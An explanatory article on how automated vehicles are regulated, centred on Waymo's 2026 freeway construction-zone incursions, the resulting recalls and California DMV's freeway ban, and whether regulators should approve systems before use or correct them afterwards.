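Countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules can recognize each other's approvals. Regulation 157, from 2020, covers Level 3 systems such as BMW's on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working group endorsed a much broader regulation for automated driving systems and sent it on for a vote in June. The new regulation combines an audit of safety management with a safety case, tests and reporting on vehicles in service. If countries adopted it in June, it could take effect in about January 2027 at the earliest. The group also prepared a parallel text for countries that rely on self-certification, including the United States.

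Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorize a vehicle before it may drive itself. The government must also write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard partly settles which human drivers to compare the cars with, because it rules out an average that includes drunk drivers. The crash rate for careful drivers is still missing, so officials will have to estimate it.

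The Act also requires a company to answer for how each authorized vehicle drives, and officials must find that company reputable, financially sound and competent. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. Withholding safety information from officials can be a crime, which would cover conduct like Cruise's after its 2023 crash. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorization. The government planned to start with pilot services and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet about how well it works.

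| System | Approval before use | Reports from service | Check on safety management | Who can halt service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No, companies certify their own vehicles | Crashes and safety defects | No required audit | The company, or NHTSA by ordering a recall |
| California | Yes, by stages, with separate approval for passenger service | Collisions and other driving data | DMV reviews evidence of readiness | DMV, by restricting or suspending a permit |
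| European Union | Yes, for each type of system | Safety-critical events and regular performance reports | Yes, by audit | National authorities |
| UN draft regulation | Yes, in countries that apply it | Similar to the EU's | Yes, by audit | The authority that approved the system |
| Britain, once fully in force | Yes, for vehicles and for operators of cars without a responsible person on board | Information set by regulations and permit conditions | Government assesses the company's competence | Government ministers |

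Officials do not study every release in depth under any of these systems. Under UN rules, authorities audit how a manufacturer manages its software updates, and the manufacturer goes back to them when an update affects something they approved. As in Waymo's own reviews, someone at the company has to decide which updates those are, so the authorities could also miss a change that seems minor.

### The spring incidents and the June recall

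The freeway case began in Phoenix, where six cars drove past ramp closure signs on April 11 and 19, 2026. According to Waymo's June recall report to NHTSA, the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had found ways to make its cars more aware of closures.

The committee met again on May 19, the day after seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It again restricted freeway driving, this time until engineers had identified and dealt with the causes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo told CNBC it had acted voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators.

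The Safety Board reviewed the issue on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8. NHTSA dates Waymo's report June 12, which is within the five working days the law allows but 25 days after the Bay Area incidents. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver.

Waymo described its remedy in an update it sent to NHTSA on July 2. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. The car must slow down for remote help to work, because at 65 mph it would travel nearly 500 feet if an agent took five seconds to answer.

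Waymo installed the software from June 16 to June 29. It began returning to freeways on June 25, a week before it sent NHTSA the full description of the remedy. This was legal because a company needs no federal permission to resume service after a recall. News reports put the return in late July, perhaps because the company brought freeway trips back gradually.

### Three cars on Highway 101 and one on Interstate 280

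The incursions continued in the fall. Using Waymo's recall documents, Rivers counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

Two incidents in the Bay Area drew the DMV's attention. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it the following week, which would fit the three incidents of November 9.

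In the other, on November 6, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, usually to protect something farther along the road. A Waymo car tried to pass the officers and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, and a video spread widely.

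On November 11, the DMV changed Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, but did not restrict its service on surface streets. The order became public on November 17. By then, Waymo had also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had allowed them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

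Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo is keeping driverless cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

The second recall followed a collision and concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6, the same day one of its cars tried to pass the traffic break. A fix for hand signals at an intersection would not necessarily enable a car to interpret a line of slow police cars on a freeway.

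### Why the DMV acted before anyone was hurt

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering zones where "construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". It also said that the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 incidents had not prevented the latest ones.

The first judgment is sound even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. If each incursion had a 24 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no collisions in the 11 fall incidents (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05), so the clean record can't rule out a risk that high. The real risk is probably much lower, but a worker on foot has little protection from a car at freeway speed.

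The evidence for the second judgment is also strong, although it does not show that the June fix was useless. Waymo's June report identified 13 cars that entered construction zones over 38 days in the spring, and its November documents list 11 incidents over 40 days in the fall. The pace looks about the same, but Waymo's fleet had grown, and the June report also mentions "other events" without counting them. A proper comparison would need the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, which Waymo has not published. The fix may have made each encounter much safer while the number of encounters rose, or it may have fixed one cause and left others, as may have happened with the school buses.

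Five Waymo cars entered Phoenix construction zones on one day, seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another, and three entered a single closure on Highway 101. Potter quotes Waymo describing the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", but failures in a fleet are connected. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, whereas cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake until somebody changes the cones, the software or the route. A rare type of closure can therefore lead several cars into areas where people are working in one night.

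Quick action after the first car could therefore also prevent most of the harm. If someone had noticed the first incursion on May 18 and closed that stretch to the fleet within minutes, perhaps six of the seven cars would have stayed out. The time the company had to act depends on how far apart the cars were, which the company did not include in its report.

In May, Waymo's own committee restricted freeway driving a day after the Bay Area incidents. In the fall, there were 11 incidents in under six weeks, but Waymo's public statements describe no general freeway pause until after the DMV's order. The company had the same authority to restrict freeway driving in November as in May, though it may have taken smaller steps that it didn't announce.

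The DMV has not published how many incursions count as an imminent hazard. A company could reasonably complain that it cannot plan around an unstated limit, and a regulator with that much discretion could act too harshly after a viral video. A fixed trigger would help with known problems. For example, the DMV could announce that if a second group of cars enters a closure after a fix, it will suspend freeway driving until it has reviewed the cause. But few people would have thought to write a rule about robotaxis overtaking a police traffic break, so officials also need the power to act on hazards that no rule describes.

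### What Waymo has to show

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions for resuming freeway driving. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). The DMV will review the company's corrective measures and decide whether freeway driving can resume. If it still finds deficiencies, the restriction will stay. The DMV has given no timetable.

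Waymo says safety is the foundation of everything it does, and that it is working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV and other state officials to return to freeways. It says it restricted freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate its performance, and that its service on surface streets continues, with more than half a million trips a week.

The DMV has not said publicly how much evidence is enough. Suppose it wanted to be 95 percent sure that the cars would enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error. If 50 test cars each met two closures a night, they could reach that number in 30 nights. A takeover by the specialist at the wheel would have to count as an error if the car would otherwise have entered the closure, and deciding whether it would have would take a simulation or a person's judgment.

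The test closures would also have to vary. The cars in Phoenix missed signs at ramps, while those in the Bay Area passed between cones in an adjacent lane, so a month of tests at well-marked ramp closures would reveal little about the Bay Area fault. The DMV could ask road crews to choose the layouts, including some that Waymo had not seen.

While the cars are barred from freeways, some trips take longer, and some riders will go by freeway with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on open freeways, as they are on city streets, the ban could lead to more injuries among those riders while it protects road workers. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the net effect on injuries without its freeway crash rates. A narrower order, limited to nights or to stretches with planned work, might have kept more of the benefits of freeway service. But it would have depended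 on complete and current closure data, and it would not have covered an unplanned traffic break.

### Approve first or correct later

Supporters of self-certification first argue that delay causes harm. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, keeping the whole fleet off the road for the nearly nine months between California's two approvals would have led to about 33 more such crashes. The actual delay affected only an expansion, so it did far less harm, but a slow regulator can cause harm that accident reports don't record.

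They can also argue that officials are unlikely to find faults in advance, because the developer knows the system best and has the data, and some faults appear only after millions of miles. California approves driverless services beforehand, and Waymo's permits already covered freeways when its cars drove into the construction zones. Prior approval did not prevent those incidents, but the state's power to restrict a permit afterwards stopped them, in California at least, before anyone was hurt.

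The case for independent approval is that correcting faults later makes the public part of the test, including road workers who, unlike passengers, have not chosen to take part. Later enforcement also works only if somebody notices the fault. A police officer saw the car on Interstate 280 and a camera recorded it, but at an empty closure at 3 a.m., the car's own data may be the only record.

A second argument is that Waymo judged its own fix. In June, it diagnosed the fault, wrote a remedy, decided that the remedy was good enough and returned its cars to the freeways, all before NHTSA had a full description of what had changed. Everyone involved may have acted carefully, but they worked for the company that had missed the fault. A tester whom the regulator chose and paid would have had less at stake in the result.

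Requiring approval before each routine software release would work poorly. If a company issued a release every two weeks and an agency took two months to review each one, about four would be waiting at any time, and the cars would keep driving with faults the company already knew how to fix. For these releases, it makes more sense for regulators to audit the company's process, require prompt reports of serious violations as well as crashes, and keep the power to stop the cars.

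Independent approval is much more useful when a company enters a new kind of road, or returns to one after its first fix has failed. These decisions are rare, and waiting a few weeks does not leave cars with known faults on those roads, because the cars are not driving there in the meantime. After a failed fix, the tester also knows what to look for. California's order now requires this kind of review for freeways. Companies may accept more independent review than the dispute suggests. When the DMV approved its April rules, Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, praised them as a "clear, workable path to test and deploy".

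The regulator would need staff who can do the work, or money to hire them. Testing the June remedy would have been a modest task. A testing firm could have closed a lane on a test track, arranged the cones as they stood in the Bay Area on May 18, then moved them slightly between runs to see whether the cars still stayed out of the lane.
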